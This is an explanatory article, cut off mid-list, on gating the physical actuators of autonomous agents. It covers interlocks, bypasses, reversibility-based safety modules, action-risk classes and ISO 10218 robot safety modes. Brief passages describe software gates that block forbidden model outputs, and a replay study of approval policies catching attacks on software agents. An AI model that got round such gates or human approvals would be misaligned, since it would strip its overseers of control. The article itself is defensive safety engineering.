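# Permission and gating schemes for the physical actuators of autonomous agents

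## What it means to gate an actuator

An actuator is a machine part that turns a command into a physical effect, such as a motor, valve, heater or lock. An autonomous agent is a system that pursues a task by choosing its own commands, without a person directing each one. Some agents run fixed control logic, while others use a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to plan a robot's movements or produce them directly. A gate is any mechanism that can refuse, delay or limit a command before the actuator carries it out.

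Gates are much older than robots. Furnaces, aircraft, reactors and spacecraft all have them, and most of the vocabulary comes from those fields. Schemes generally sort actions into classes by their possible harm, with stricter gates for actions that could hurt more people or can't be undone. Commands from learning systems are newer. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) on plants with major accident hazards, treats any learning system in direct control of a process as "novel" and calls for an adequate assessment of the risks.

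### The path of one command

Suppose an agent running a small chemical plant has to prepare a tank for cleaning. It works out that the tank must be empty and issues a command to open the drain valve. The command starts as a line of text or a structured message. Software looks up which valve it refers to and passes it to a controller, an industrial computer that reads the plant's sensors and sets its own electrical outputs. The controller raises the signal on one wire, and a converter turns that signal into air pressure. The air comes from a compressor, which supplies the force to open the valve. It pushes a diaphragm against a spring, the valve stem rises, and liquid starts to drain.

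A gate can be placed at any of these points. A gate near the planner has access to the reasons for a command, while one closer to the valve has less information but there are fewer ways to bypass it.

| Where the gate sits | Information available there | What it can stop | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The task, the plan, the instructions received | A plan that makes no sense or serves a bad purpose | Misleading instructions, the model's own errors, commands from any other source |
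| Software layer | Who is asking, the type of action, its settings, the written policy | Actions outside the agent's permissions | Any route to the controller that skips the check |
| Controller | Sensor readings and the state of other equipment | Actions under the wrong physical conditions | A faulty sensor, an altered program, an override |
| Power supply | Often a single on-off signal | All movement that draws on that supply | Rewiring, stored energy, gravity |
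| Moving part | None | Travel past a mechanical stop | Tools and physical access |

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a three-phase gate for the software layer. The language model proposes an action from a fixed list of types. A checker that contains no language model then compares the proposal with the policy and allows or denies it. If the checker allows it, a separate adapter turns the proposal into the real call. As long as the checker works correctly and every command passes through it, no output from the model can cause a forbidden action. The guarantee covers only authorisation, so an agent that the policy allows to open a drain valve can still open it on the wrong day.

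The gate at the power supply is cruder. *Safety Instrumented Functions and Systems*, a textbook chapter on industrial shutdown equipment, describes a common version that places a solenoid, a small electrically operated valve, in the air line of the main valve. While current flows, the solenoid passes the controller's air through to the main valve's diaphragm. When a trip signal cuts the current, the solenoid blocks that air and vents the air already in the diaphragm, and a spring shuts the main valve regardless of the controller's command. HSE similarly advises that a trip signal for a motor can normally act directly on the final contactor, the heavy switch that feeds the motor, because programmable motor controls can fail in ways that are hard to predict.

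A gate close to the motor can still be unreliable. Actuators are often the least reliable part of a shutdown, according to HSE, and a valve that sticks open makes every gate upstream of it ineffective. Using several gates also gives little protection against a common-cause failure, a single fault or error that disables them all. The textbook therefore recommends separate sensors and a separate controller for shutdown, since a fault in shared hardware would disable both regulation and protection.

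### Permission, interlock, permissive, inhibit, authority limit, bypass

A *permission* lets an agent take a given class of action, and is granted by a person or a written policy. A parent who lets a teenager use the oven but not the deep fryer has granted one permission and withheld another. The permission to use the oven does not depend on the oven's state.

An *interlock* blocks an action unless the equipment meets a stated physical condition. For example, an interlock prevents a microwave oven from running with its door open. All About Circuits' *Permissive and Interlock Circuits* describes a motor with one switch for forward and another for reverse. Closing both at once would short the supply, so electricians wire the switches so that powering either one breaks the other's circuit. HSE distinguishes interlocks from trips. An interlock prevents an action that might start a hazard, and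 releases by itself once the condition is met. A trip responds to a hazard that has already begun, and should normally stay tripped until someone resets it.

A *permissive* is a signal that a condition holds, which enables an action or allows an operator to switch off a protection. In the burner control that All About Circuits describes, switches for fuel pressure, air flow, damper position and the access door are wired in series, so the fuel valve gets no current until all of them close. Permissives often apply only at the start. A car with an automatic gearbox may need the driver's foot on the brake to start the engine, but the engine keeps running when the driver lifts that foot. In Automation Forum's example, a pump can start only if its suction valve is open, but if the valve closes later, the pump keeps running unless the designers have added a separate interlock or shutdown. An agent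 that relies only on a start-up check has no protection if conditions change during the action.

An *inhibit* is a physical break between an energy source and an actuator that must be removed before the actuator can work. Unplugging a table saw before changing the blade creates one. A 2018 NASA glossary gives two examples, a relay between a battery and an explosive charge and a latch valve between a pressurised fuel tank and a thruster. NASA considers the software that opens and closes the relay a control of the inhibit, not an inhibit itself, and calls a command that removes a safety inhibit a "critical software command".

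An *authority limit* is a cap on how far, how fast or how often a controller may move an actuator. For example, the stop inside a shower tap keeps the handle from turning all the way to scalding. A command that exceeds the limit still goes through, but in a reduced form.

A *bypass* is a deliberate, recorded suspension of a gate, such as for maintenance or start-up. A repairer properly bypasses a tumble dryer's door switch by taping it down to watch the drum turn, hanging a note on the machine, and removing the tape before leaving. The record distinguishes a bypass from sabotage or forgetfulness. The *Interlock Bypass Program* of Jefferson Lab, an American accelerator laboratory, requires a trained person, a tag or log entry, and a removal date. The log automatically emails the owner of the affected system.

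Engineers use "interlock" and "inhibit" inconsistently. The OPC Foundation's *Interlocks*, part of an industry specification for undersea equipment, defines an interlock as a "control permissive" that may only warn the operator and that operators with enough access can override. Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* lists "inhibit" as a synonym for bypass. In that sense, inhibiting a shutdown system leaves its plant unprotected, whereas inhibiting a thruster usually means preventing it from firing.

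### Reach and reversibility

Schemes that sort actions by possible harm use two scales. *Physical reach* covers the space an actuator can reach, the speed, force and energy it can apply, and the people and equipment it can affect. *Reversibility* is how easily and reliably someone can undo an action's effects. In early research on automated planning, an action was either reversible or not, depending on whether some sequence of further actions could restore the starting state. Later work, which *POLAR* (2026) reviews, treated reversibility as a matter of degree and developed several ways to measure it.

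An action's reach and its reversibility can vary independently. When a mobile robot sweeps a long arm across three metres of empty floor, the action has a wide reach, but the arm can simply swing back. Closing a pair of cutters on an optical fibre moves the blades only a few millimetres with little force, but the cut is permanent, although a technician can splice the fibre at a cost. Pressing a light switch is small and easy to undo, while emptying a drum of solvent into a street drain is large and close to final. A scheme based only on reach would put its heaviest gates on the arm sweep and allow the fibre cut unchecked, while one based only on reversibility would put the cut in the same class as the solvent.

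*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses a similar pair of axes for software agents, reversibility and how much damage a wrong action would do. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort the actions of software agents into five classes by reversibility alone, but warn against using the classes as a substitute for severity. An action can harm people before anyone reverses its effects. A further difficulty is that the class of a physical action depends on the surroundings as well as on the command. The sweep of the arm is harmless and reversible when the floor is empty, but neither when a person is in the way.

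### Two ways to be wrong

A gate makes a *false refusal* when it blocks an action that was safe or needed, and a *missed refusal* when it allows an action it should have blocked. The electricity industry has terms for avoiding the equivalent errors in protective equipment. "Security" is the avoidance of needless outages, and "dependability" is the probability that the equipment cuts the power when it should.

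*Safety Instrumented Functions and Systems* applies both words to an oil pipeline with shut-off valves to stop leaks. With two valves in series, either can stop a leak, but either closing by accident also stops the oil. With the valves on parallel branches, oil flows as long as one is open, but a leak continues unless both close. Suppose, for illustration, that each valve has a 1% chance of sticking open during a leak and a 1% chance of closing when there is none, and that the valves fail independently.

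| Arrangement | Leak continues (missed refusal) | Needless stop (false refusal) |
|---|---|---|
| One valve | 1% | 1% |
| Two in series | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two in parallel | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two parallel branches, two valves in each | 0.02% | 0.04% |

With two valves, the designer can reduce only one of the two errors. Four valves reduce both, but require four times as much hardware as a single valve. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the valves fail independently. The textbook's series pair has an electric motor on one valve and a piston on the other, so a single cause is less likely to disable both.

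Designers face the same choice when they set the threshold for suspicion in gates that judge commands, and better information can offer a way out. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of software agents under several approval policies. Asking a person only about high-severity calls caught 9 of the 29 attacks that they could tie to a particular action, and interrupted harmless runs 1,087 times. A policy based on whether a call reads or writes caught 18, with 1,895 interruptions. A guard that also tracked whether the agent had already read data, and then asked before any contact with an unapproved outside address, caught all 29 with only nine more interruptions than the read/write policy. All the extra catches depended on treating web retrieval as a possible leak, so the result may not carry over to other attacks, let alone to machinery.

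Human approvers also make mistakes. People who see too many prompts click "approve" by reflex, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework* calls "approval fatigue", so too many false alarms lead them to approve actions they should refuse. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant will fail to take the correct action about one time in ten, or one in a hundred at best.

### Refusal has effects too

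The *safe state* is the condition that designers choose for a machine to end up in when a gate refuses or stops an action. The choice is easy for the drain valve, which the spring pushes shut. A valve that supplies cooling water to a heat-producing reaction is dangerous when shut, so the designer fits one that springs open. HSE distinguishes passive safe states, which a plant reaches by losing power or by isolation, from active ones, which need continued effort, such as emergency cooling or the injection of a chemical that slows the reaction. Active safe states are more exposed to common-cause failures because they depend on supplies of electricity, air or water. If a gate stops a crane by cutting its power in mid-lift, the crane needs a brake that grips without power, or it will drop the load.

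*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts blocking a software message, which leaves nothing behind, with refusing a command to a robot, which still has joints in some position, forces at its points of contact and perhaps people close by. Stop commands need particular care, because a gate that holds back a stop keeps the machine moving. The design in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) never revokes a command that the plant's policy has labelled as a stop, but an unlabelled stop goes through the same checks as any other command and can fail them.

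### What file permissions leave out

Gating an actuator differs from guarding a file. An operating system checks once whether a user may change a file, the change takes a moment, and a backup can restore the old version. A physical action can take much longer, may need further checks while it is under way, and can't be undone from a backup.

A physical action can be impossible to undo. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, described the database transaction, a change that happens completely or not at all and survives failures. He told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that transactions need actions that can be reversed, and that a hole drilled in metal is "really hard to undo". Actions like drilling allow only compensation, a further action that makes up for some of the effect. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration, even in software: a full record of the earlier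 state, the ability to restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Once a fibre is cut, a perfect record of its uncut state meets the first condition but doesn't help meet the second. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works had any mechanism for rolling back an agent's decisions, and that mechanisms for undoing effects in the outside world were rarer still.

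Physical actions are also not *atomic*, Gray's word for all or nothing. A large valve takes seconds to open, and a refusal that arrives partway through leaves it half open with liquid already flowing. When a software update reaches only half of a web service's servers, the service can often keep running while its operators decide what to do. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) rejects waiting as the default for robots, because a robot with half an update to its grasping skill may move its arm wrongly in the meantime. It proposes returning automatically to the last recorded version. This restores the software but doesn't undo physical effects, such as an object the arm has already dropped.

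Finally, the world can change between approval and movement. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes this problem in web-browsing agents, which look at a page, reason for seconds or longer, and then act on a page that may have changed. A robot that sees an empty doorway and reasons for as long before moving runs the same risk. One answer is to check again just before acting. *Incremental Consistency Execution for Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (2026) separates "producing the intent to act" from "committing the act", and for industrial devices it repeats the authorisation and safety interlock checks at commitment, however recently they passed. *Execution-Time Validation* adds a deadline after which a command expires. But one of its two modes leaves the interval between the last check and the command's release unprotected, and the scheme never detects a change that no one has entered in the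 system's records. If a person steps under the drain pipe in that interval, their safety depends on a later gate, at the controller or the air supply, and on whether that gate can still act once the valve has begun to move.

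## Ranking actions by whether a robot can undo them

A written policy covers only the situations its writers thought of, and a robot that works in people's homes will meet others. Kruusmaa, Gavshin and Eppendahl (2007) proposed a general rule for those cases and made it the title of their paper, *Don't Do Things You Can't Undo*. They speculated that the worst things a robot can do, such as damaging itself or its surroundings, are mostly irreversible. For example, a robot can't get back after it falls down a staircase it can't climb or pushes shut a door it can't open. A programmer could have the robot avoid any action it can't reverse, instead of writing separate routines for stairs and doors.

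Gavšin, the paper's second author, later turned the rule into a gate in his doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Robot Safety through Reversibility of Actions* (2011), which uses the Estonian spelling of his name. The thesis describes a safety module that the robot's control system must consult before each action, and gives two ways to calculate how irreversible an action is.

### The safety module

The module works in five steps.

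1. The control system submits a proposed action *a* and the current state *s*, which is its description of the robot and the surroundings.
2. The module looks for a written rule that covers this action in this state. A designer might forbid the robot to push any object, or allow pushing as long as the robot then informs the user. If a rule applies, it settles the matter.
3. If no rule applies, the module calculates Irr(s, a), the irreversibility of action *a* in state *s*. The value is zero for a perfectly reversible action and infinite for one with no way back. The module also produces an undo path, a sequence of further actions that should restore *s*.
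4. The module allows the action if Irr(s, a) is below a threshold that the designer has chosen, and refuses it otherwise.
5. Along with its permission, the module can return follow-up actions that the robot must carry out, usually the undo path.

Gavšin's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that needs to move a chair to clean beneath it. If no rule mentions chairs, the module allows the push when the robot can drive round the chair and push it back, on condition that it does so afterwards. If the detour would take too long or drain too much of the battery, Irr(s, a) exceeds the threshold and the module does not allow the push.

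### Measuring the difference after an undo

In the simpler way to calculate Irr(s, a), the designer pairs each action with a reverse action, such as a step back for a step forward. The robot tries an action, then its reverse. The distance between its sensor readings before the action and after the reverse measures how irreversible the action was. This method needs no map and no concept of an object.

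For example, a robot might have one sensor, which measures the distance to whatever is in front of it, and a threshold of 0.5. If it starts 12 units from a wall and drives 10 forward and 10 back, it ends 12 units away. The difference is 0, so the module will allow that action from there in future. If it starts 8 units away, it hits the wall and its motors stall. It then backs up the full 10 and ends 10 units from the wall. The difference is 2, so the module will refuse the action from there. The robot now avoids driving into walls, although nobody has programmed it to recognise a wall or a collision.

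To judge a new situation, the module searches its record for trials of the same action that began with similar readings. At 11.5 units from the wall, it finds the trial from 12, which is close enough, and predicts an irreversibility of 0. When several past trials qualify, Gavšin's experiments use a weighted average, with a weight of 1 for the closest trial, 1/8 for the second closest and 1/27 for the third. If no trial is close enough, the method makes no prediction, and the designer has to decide what the gate does. Waghmare and Sufi put any action that their software classifier doesn't recognise into the strictest class.

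This calculation has two weaknesses. First, a robot that starts 9.7 units from the wall also hits it but ends at 10, a difference of only 0.3. The module would allow this collision, so the threshold in effect sets how hard a collision the designer will tolerate. Second, if the obstacle is a light box that slides 2 units when pushed, the readings are 8 before and 10 after, as with the wall. The module therefore refuses both actions, even if moving the box would do no harm.

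### Planning a way back

The second method uses a model of the surroundings. A planner proposes candidate paths, each beginning with the action in question, and a simulator runs them to find out which ones return to the starting state. Gavšin treats costs as negative numbers and defines three quantities:

Cₚ(s, a) = the minimum of Σ Rᵢ · Pᵢ, over the outcomes of path *p* that end in *s*

C(s, a) = the maximum of Cₚ(s, a), over all candidate paths

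Irr(s, a) = −C(s, a)

Here Rᵢ is the cost of step *i* and Pᵢ is the probability that the step has the given outcome. For each path, the minimum gives the highest-cost outcome that still returns to *s*. The maximum then gives the path for which that cost is lowest. If no path returns to *s*, C(s, a) is minus infinity. In one of the thesis's experiments, the cost of a step is the distance driven in metres or the angle turned in radians, multiplied by a hundred if the simulator detects a collision.

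This version can distinguish the box from the wall because the robot can restore the starting state by driving round the box and pushing it back. It can also classify pushing the box into a corner as irreversible, since the robot then has no room to get behind the box.

However, the formula can assign a lower cost to an unreliable way back than to a reliable one, because it ignores outcomes that fail to return and multiplies each cost by its probability. A step with a cost of 10 counts as 10 if it always works, but as 1 if it works one time in ten.

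*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) separates two costs of undoing an action. An action is *weakly* reversible if every possible outcome has a path back to the original state that may succeed. Its weak budget is the lowest cost of such a path from the worst outcome. An action is *strongly* reversible if some policy is guaranteed to return to the original state eventually, and its strong budget is the most that this could cost.

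Canonaco and colleagues use a shopping agent as an example. The agent can undo adding an item to the cart by removing it, at a cost of 1. To undo an order that has already shipped, it must return the item at a cost of 10, search for it again and put it back in the cart, for a total cost of 12. But the item may go out of stock just as the agent adds it, and then the agent has to search again. The agent will eventually succeed, on the usual assumption that an outcome which is always possible eventually occurs, but there is no limit to the number of attempts. The weak budget is therefore 12, while the strong budget is unbounded. A robot that has to pick up a slippery cup to put it back on its shelf faces much the same problem. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent ask a person before taking any action without an acceptable strong budget.

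### What ran on real robots

The 2007 experiments used a real Khepera II robot, about 7 centimetres across, with eight proximity sensors. Inside two small boxes, it made a random move, then the reverse of that move, then another random move. The researchers compared the reversibility method, which had only the proximity readings, with a standard trial-and-error learning method that received a penalty at each collision. When the robot could only drive forwards and backwards, both methods predicted collisions with about 80% accuracy within 200 to 300 steps. When it could also turn, their accuracy took about 2,000 steps to level off.

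Gavšin repeated the comparison in simulation, with the Khepera and with a much larger robot, the Scitos G5. After 3,900 steps, both methods were right 70–90% of the time, with the reversibility method 5–10% behind. He then loaded the simulated experience into a real Scitos. There the method began at 65–70% and reached about 80%, so much of what it had learned in simulation carried over. A further experiment, on inferring from sensor data which actions reverse each other, ran only in simulation.

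None of these tests tested the gate itself, because the robots moved at random and the researchers scored the predictions without blocking any moves. An accuracy of 80% would also be poor for a gate on anything dangerous.

The model-based version controlled a robot's movements both in simulation and on a real Scitos robot. The robot had to cover a 5-by-4-metre floor, divided into 80 cells, with a movable round object somewhere on it. Gavšin ran five trials in each setting.

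| What the module allowed | Cells covered | Where the object ended up | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | All 80 | 1.5–1.9 m from its starting point on average | Shortest |
| Only actions that don't move the object | 76–79 | Almost where it started | At least 50% longer |
| Reversible pushes, followed by the undo path | All 80 | Very close to where it started | 3–10% longer |

The reversibility module thus matched the unrestricted robot's coverage and came close to the cautious robot's record with the object. A simple ban on contact made the robot less thorough and also slower, because it kept approaching the blocked cells from new angles before giving up. The conditions were easy, though, with a single round object that the robot could identify by its radius. Preparing the undo paths for the real room still took about four hours of computing beforehand.

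### Later methods

A robot can also undo actions to recover from errors that no gate prevented. *Modelling reversible execution of robotic assembly* (Laursen, Ellekilde and Schultz, 2018) presents a programming language in which an assembly program can run backwards. When a part jams, the robot reverses to an earlier point and tries again. If simply inverting a step wouldn't work, the programmer supplies another way to reverse it. In 200 consecutive assemblies, this automatically corrected 18 of 22 errors.

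Gavšin had to choose his distance measures and thresholds by hand. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) describes a Google Research method that learns to recognise irreversible steps from recordings of an agent's behaviour. A neural network receives pairs of moments in shuffled order and predicts which came first. If a glass falls and shatters, the whole glass always precedes the broken one, so the network learns to predict the order with high confidence. The order is hard to predict for a rubber ball, because it bounces back up. The method treats a step as irreversible when the network's confidence passes a threshold.

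Ferret describes two uses for that estimate. One is a gate that rejects irreversible actions and makes the agent choose again, and the other only subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, an agent choosing at random with the gate kept the pole up for the maximum of 50,000 steps, while standard agents typically managed fewer than 3,000. The penalty suited Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes in a warehouse. Only about 1% of actions in the game are irreversible, but roughly half the levels require at least one of them, so a perfect gate would make those levels impossible. The agent with the penalty solved virtually every level.

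PAINT, the method in *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), trains an agent to avoid states it can't leave without assistance, such as when it has knocked an object off the table, and to call for help when it predicts that it is in one. A person then resets the scene and labels some of the agent's recent states as reversible or not. Few labels are needed because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. The person can label the middle state, which settles half of the sequence, and repeat with the other half until they find where the states became irreversible. In a simulated maze, about 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states. On simulated object-handling tasks, the agent needed around 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

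The agent calls for help after the mistake, so PAINT reduces the need for supervision during training but doesn't gate irreversible actions. It is also overcautious. In the maze, it classed almost everything off the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could have left freely. This did no harm in a maze with one goal, but in a robot with varied tasks, each such error could cause a false refusal.

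### From a cost to a class

The simplest way to sort actions by a continuous undo cost is to set thresholds. In Gavšin's floor-covering experiment, an action with an undo cost of 2 or less is "super-reversible", and the module stops looking for a better path. An action with a cost above 2 and up to 20 is reversible, and anything higher is irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how software agents can revise their work midway, likewise counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it is impossible or prohibitively costly. An action classed as irreversible in such schemes may therefore still be possible to undo, and a different cost limit could change its class.

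In most scales published in 2026, people assign the classes without doing the calculation. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the actions of software agents at financial institutions into twelve classes. Each agent's profile lists its permitted and prohibited classes.

| Class | Example | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Look up transactions | Not applicable |
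| A2 Analyse or compute | Run a simulation | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a draft email | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest an escalation | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Add a case note | Reversible |
| A6 Submit or commit internally | Merge code | Semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card | Partially reversible |
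| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
| A12 Delegate or spawn | Create sub-agents | Amplifying |

Reversibility only partly determines the order. Blocking a card ranks above notifying a customer, although a block is easier to reverse, and the top class has no reversibility grade. Severity and the power to cause further actions evidently also affect the order. The table also doesn't cover movement, whose class depends on the surroundings as well as the command.

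*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) covers physical agents such as autonomous vehicles and surgical robots. It scores each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility. Its illustrative physical agent totals 23, an average of 1.92, and scores 3 on reversibility, autonomy, authority to act and how widely it could cause harm. A single 3 puts an agent in the highest risk tier, so that low scores elsewhere can't average a serious risk away. But the score applies to the whole agent, so a robot arm would be in the top tier whether it was about to wave or to cut a cable. The score can therefore help decide how much oversight the robot needs, but not which commands to block.

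People also disagree about how reversible particular actions are. Liu and colleagues score their example of a commerce agent, a type that can make payments, as "fully reversible", whereas Hsu and colleagues list executing a payment as irreversible. In Waghmare and Sufi's work, one of the two reviewed a sample of 148 of their draft ratings with help from an AI system. The reviewer's ratings matched the draft in 75 cases, were stricter in 67 and more lenient in six. Some of the differences arose over who would have to undo the action and whether an outsider might already have noticed the change.

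### Objections to the principle

Many useful actions are irreversible. A vacuum cleaner doesn't need to be able to put the dirt back, and almost nothing a robot does when it cooks, drills or cuts hair can be undone. Gavšin accepts this. In his scheme, the designer builds a robot for certain irreversible actions, the user buys it knowing what they are, and written rules allow them before the module calculates Irr(s, a). This is reasonable for a vacuum cleaner, but in a general-purpose robot it exempts the actions that would most need checking. A cooking robot that is allowed to use a knife, for example, needs some other gate to keep the knife away from fingers.

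Gavšin notes that in most environments, a robot that only avoided irreversible actions would do nothing, which he calls usually the safest option. He therefore gives the robot its goals separately and reserves the principle for unforeseen situations or for choosing between otherwise equal options. For example, if two unexplored routes are the same length, the robot should take the one it can come back along. The module calculates Irr(s, a) for a proposed action but not for standing still, so it doesn't estimate the harm of refusing to act. Standing still can also have irreversible results, as when a pan catches fire and the robot does nothing.

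The most serious objection is that the sensors can miss harm. Suppose the obstacle 8 units away is a person. The robot drives 10 units forward, knocks the person back by 2, and returns. If the person then returns to their original position, the sensor again reads 8, the difference is 0, and the module records a perfectly reversible action. A similar error occurred in the 2007 experiments, when the robot's wheels occasionally stuck on the uneven floor. Because a stuck robot ends where it began, the method rated its actions as perfectly reversible while the motors were stalling.

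Software has the same problem on a smaller scale. Waghmare and Sufi found that deleting a table an agent had created could make a database look exactly as it did before, but also erase a row someone had added in the meantime. Physical changes are even harder to track. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that a failed physical action can change the positions of objects, the condition of materials and the remaining supplies without leaving a complete record.

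Gavšin replies that the principle is abstract enough to cover injuries, since injuring someone has an irreversible consequence. This is true only if the state *s* includes the person's condition. In his experiments, the state consisted of distance readings or of the positions of the robot and one object, and a broken wrist would not have changed either. He acknowledges that the model-based method can be no better than the system that identifies the state. Under safety rules for machinery, the test is instead whether the injured person would recover. Gavšin requires any robot with his module to meet the relevant mechanical safety standards as well.

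## Factory robots and their limits on power, speed and space

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, restricts when a robot arm may move, how fast and how far, and in some applications how hard it may press on a person. It doesn't classify movements by whether the robot can reverse them, because an easily reversed movement can still injure someone. Reversibility matters only for injuries, since whether the victim would normally recover helps determine how reliable a gate must be.

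The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition of its safety standard for industrial robots in February 2025, replacing one from 2011. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the robot itself, meaning the arm, its controller and the equipment for programming it. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished installation, including the tool on the end of the arm, the workpieces and the program. The installation needs its own assessment because the same arm might carry a small harmful load or a large harmless one. ISO's examples are a hot metal bolt and a box of paper tissues.

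The gates mostly work separately from the program that moves the arm. The association of German accident insurers, DGUV, explains in its guidance on the 2011 edition that a production program doesn't normally meet the safety requirements, so an independent system has to monitor the robot. That system measures position and speed but has no information about the task, so it works the same way whether the commands come from a fixed program or a foundation model. This is useful because a model's movements are harder to predict. The American workplace safety regulator, OSHA, says that even with ordinary programs, a robot's movements are predictable only while the workpieces and surroundings stay the same, and that rare steps in a long program can surprise people.

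### Selecting a mode

A selector switch determines which gates apply. The operator must be able to lock it in each position and remove the key. DGUV also accepts access codes if they are equally safe.

| Mode | Fences, light curtains and other safeguards | Speed | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Closed or working | Full | Stay outside the guarded area |
| Manual, reduced speed | May be open | At most 250 mm/s | Hold an enabling switch and a motion button |
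| Manual, high speed | May be open | Up to full | The same, from a protected position |

When a technician carries the key into the robot's enclosure, nobody can switch the robot to automatic while the technician is inside. For an autonomous agent, the key is a permission that its software can't grant itself. An access code gives less protection, since an agent that has the code could enter it.

The speed limit in the second mode dates from 1987 or earlier. OSHA (1987) cited an American standard that recommended at most 250 mm/s during programming. At that speed, a person in the open can usually step away, and DGUV considers bumping generally the only hazard. It advises a lower speed where the arm could crush or shear someone. The 2011 edition let manufacturers omit safety monitoring of the reduced speed and rely on the enabling switch alone. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, a 2024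 interview from the automation company KEBA about the draft, reported that safe monitoring would become compulsory for all but the weakest robots.

In manual mode, the robot loses its permission to move at high speed if nobody presses the enabling switch for more than five minutes, and the technician has to select high speed again. The technician also needs a protected place to stand, such as a gap of at least half a metre between the fence and the space the robot can reach.

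### The three-position enabling switch

Programmers often teach a robot its movements by standing next to it with a handheld control unit, the teach pendant. The fence can't protect them there, so the pendant has an enabling switch. As IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* explains, the switch has three positions:

1. While the programmer isn't touching the switch, its contact is open and the robot can't move.
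2. When the programmer presses it halfway, the contact closes and the robot can move.
3. When the programmer squeezes it all the way, the contact opens again and the robot stops.

The third position exists because startled people either let go or grip harder, and nobody can predict which. A two-position switch would keep the robot running if the person gripped harder. After a full squeeze, the contact stays open while the switch returns to its resting position, so relaxing the hand doesn't set the robot moving again.

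Pressing the enabling switch should not start anything. Under IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2020), the standard for the switch itself, the switch's signal only allows a separate start control to work, so the programmer also holds down a motion button for the desired direction. The enabling switch provides a permissive that must last for the whole movement, unlike the check on a pump's suction valve, which applies only at the start.

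The enabling switch must have fail-safe wiring, but the motion button doesn't need it, so a fault in the button's circuit can start the robot as soon as the programmer presses the enabling switch. DGUV recommends telling workers about this risk in training. The enabling switch also protects only the person holding it, so a second person who has to work inside the enclosure needs additional protection, such as another enabling switch.

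The robot can move only while someone holds the switch, so the switch suits teaching and testing but not the unattended operation that companies buy robots for. In automatic mode, sensors and fences replace the switch.

### Protective stops and emergency stops

A protective stop starts automatically when a safeguard detects a problem, for instance when someone opens a gate or breaks the beam of a light curtain. A person starts an emergency stop by pressing a red button on a yellow background. Releasing that button must not restart the robot, which has to wait for a separate start command.

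An emergency stop must end with the power to the motors off, whereas a protective stop may also leave it on if the robot's standstill is monitored. The electrical standard for machinery defines three categories of stop:

| Category | What happens | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once and mechanical brakes stop the arm | Frequent use wears out the brakes |
| 1 | The motors brake the arm, then the power goes off | The braking electronics could fail during the stop |
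| 2 | The motors brake the arm and hold it still under power | The standstill itself needs monitoring |

In a category 1 stop, a timer cuts the power after a set interval in case the electronics fail and the arm keeps moving or accelerates. Newer controllers also check that the arm is slowing down as it should. Universal Robots uses category 1 for the emergency stop on its arms and category 2 for the stop that light curtains and scanners trigger. Category 2 makes sense for a gate that operates many times a day, because the arm can resume without powering up again.

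Power-off is a safe state for a fixed-base arm with good brakes, but not for a legged robot, which may fall over.

### Limits on axes and space

The standard deals with reach by defining spaces around the robot. The *maximum space* is everything the arm, its tool and its workpiece can sweep through. The *restricted space* is the part left after the installer fits limits. OSHA's manual also shows a smaller *operating space*, which the robot uses for its task, and a *safeguarded space* surrounded by protective devices.

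Suppose a factory robot's arm has a reach of 2 metres, including its tool. If its base can turn all the way round, the arm can sweep a circle of about 12.6 square metres. Limiting the base to half a turn reduces this to about 6.3 square metres, and people can use the other half of the circle. The limits must hold at full speed, so the layout also has to allow for the distance the arm needs to stop.

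The 2011 edition required robots to allow fixed mechanical stops on the axis with the longest travel. For the next two axes, manufacturers could offer mechanical, electromechanical or electronic limits. DGUV observed that new installations rarely used axis switches any more and mostly relied on safe monitoring by the controller. A steel stop works without power or sensors, but it stays in one position until someone moves it. Software can give the permitted space almost any shape, but it depends on sensors and a controller. The 2025 edition names both types, along with "dynamic limiting", which changes the permitted space automatically during the robot's cycle. For example, a robot serving two workbenches could keep out of whichever one a person is loading.

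The restricted space, like an authority limit, applies to commands from any source. It does not prevent harmful actions inside the boundary, such as welding the wrong part or crushing a component the robot was supposed to pick up.

### From an injury to a failure rate

All these gates can fail. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related controls of machines, sets out how designers can decide how reliable a gate has to be. They ask three questions about the hazard:

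- Would the injury be slight and normally reversible, or serious, meaning normally irreversible or fatal?
- Are people exposed seldom or briefly, or often or for long periods?
- Could they avoid or limit the harm under some conditions, or scarcely at all?

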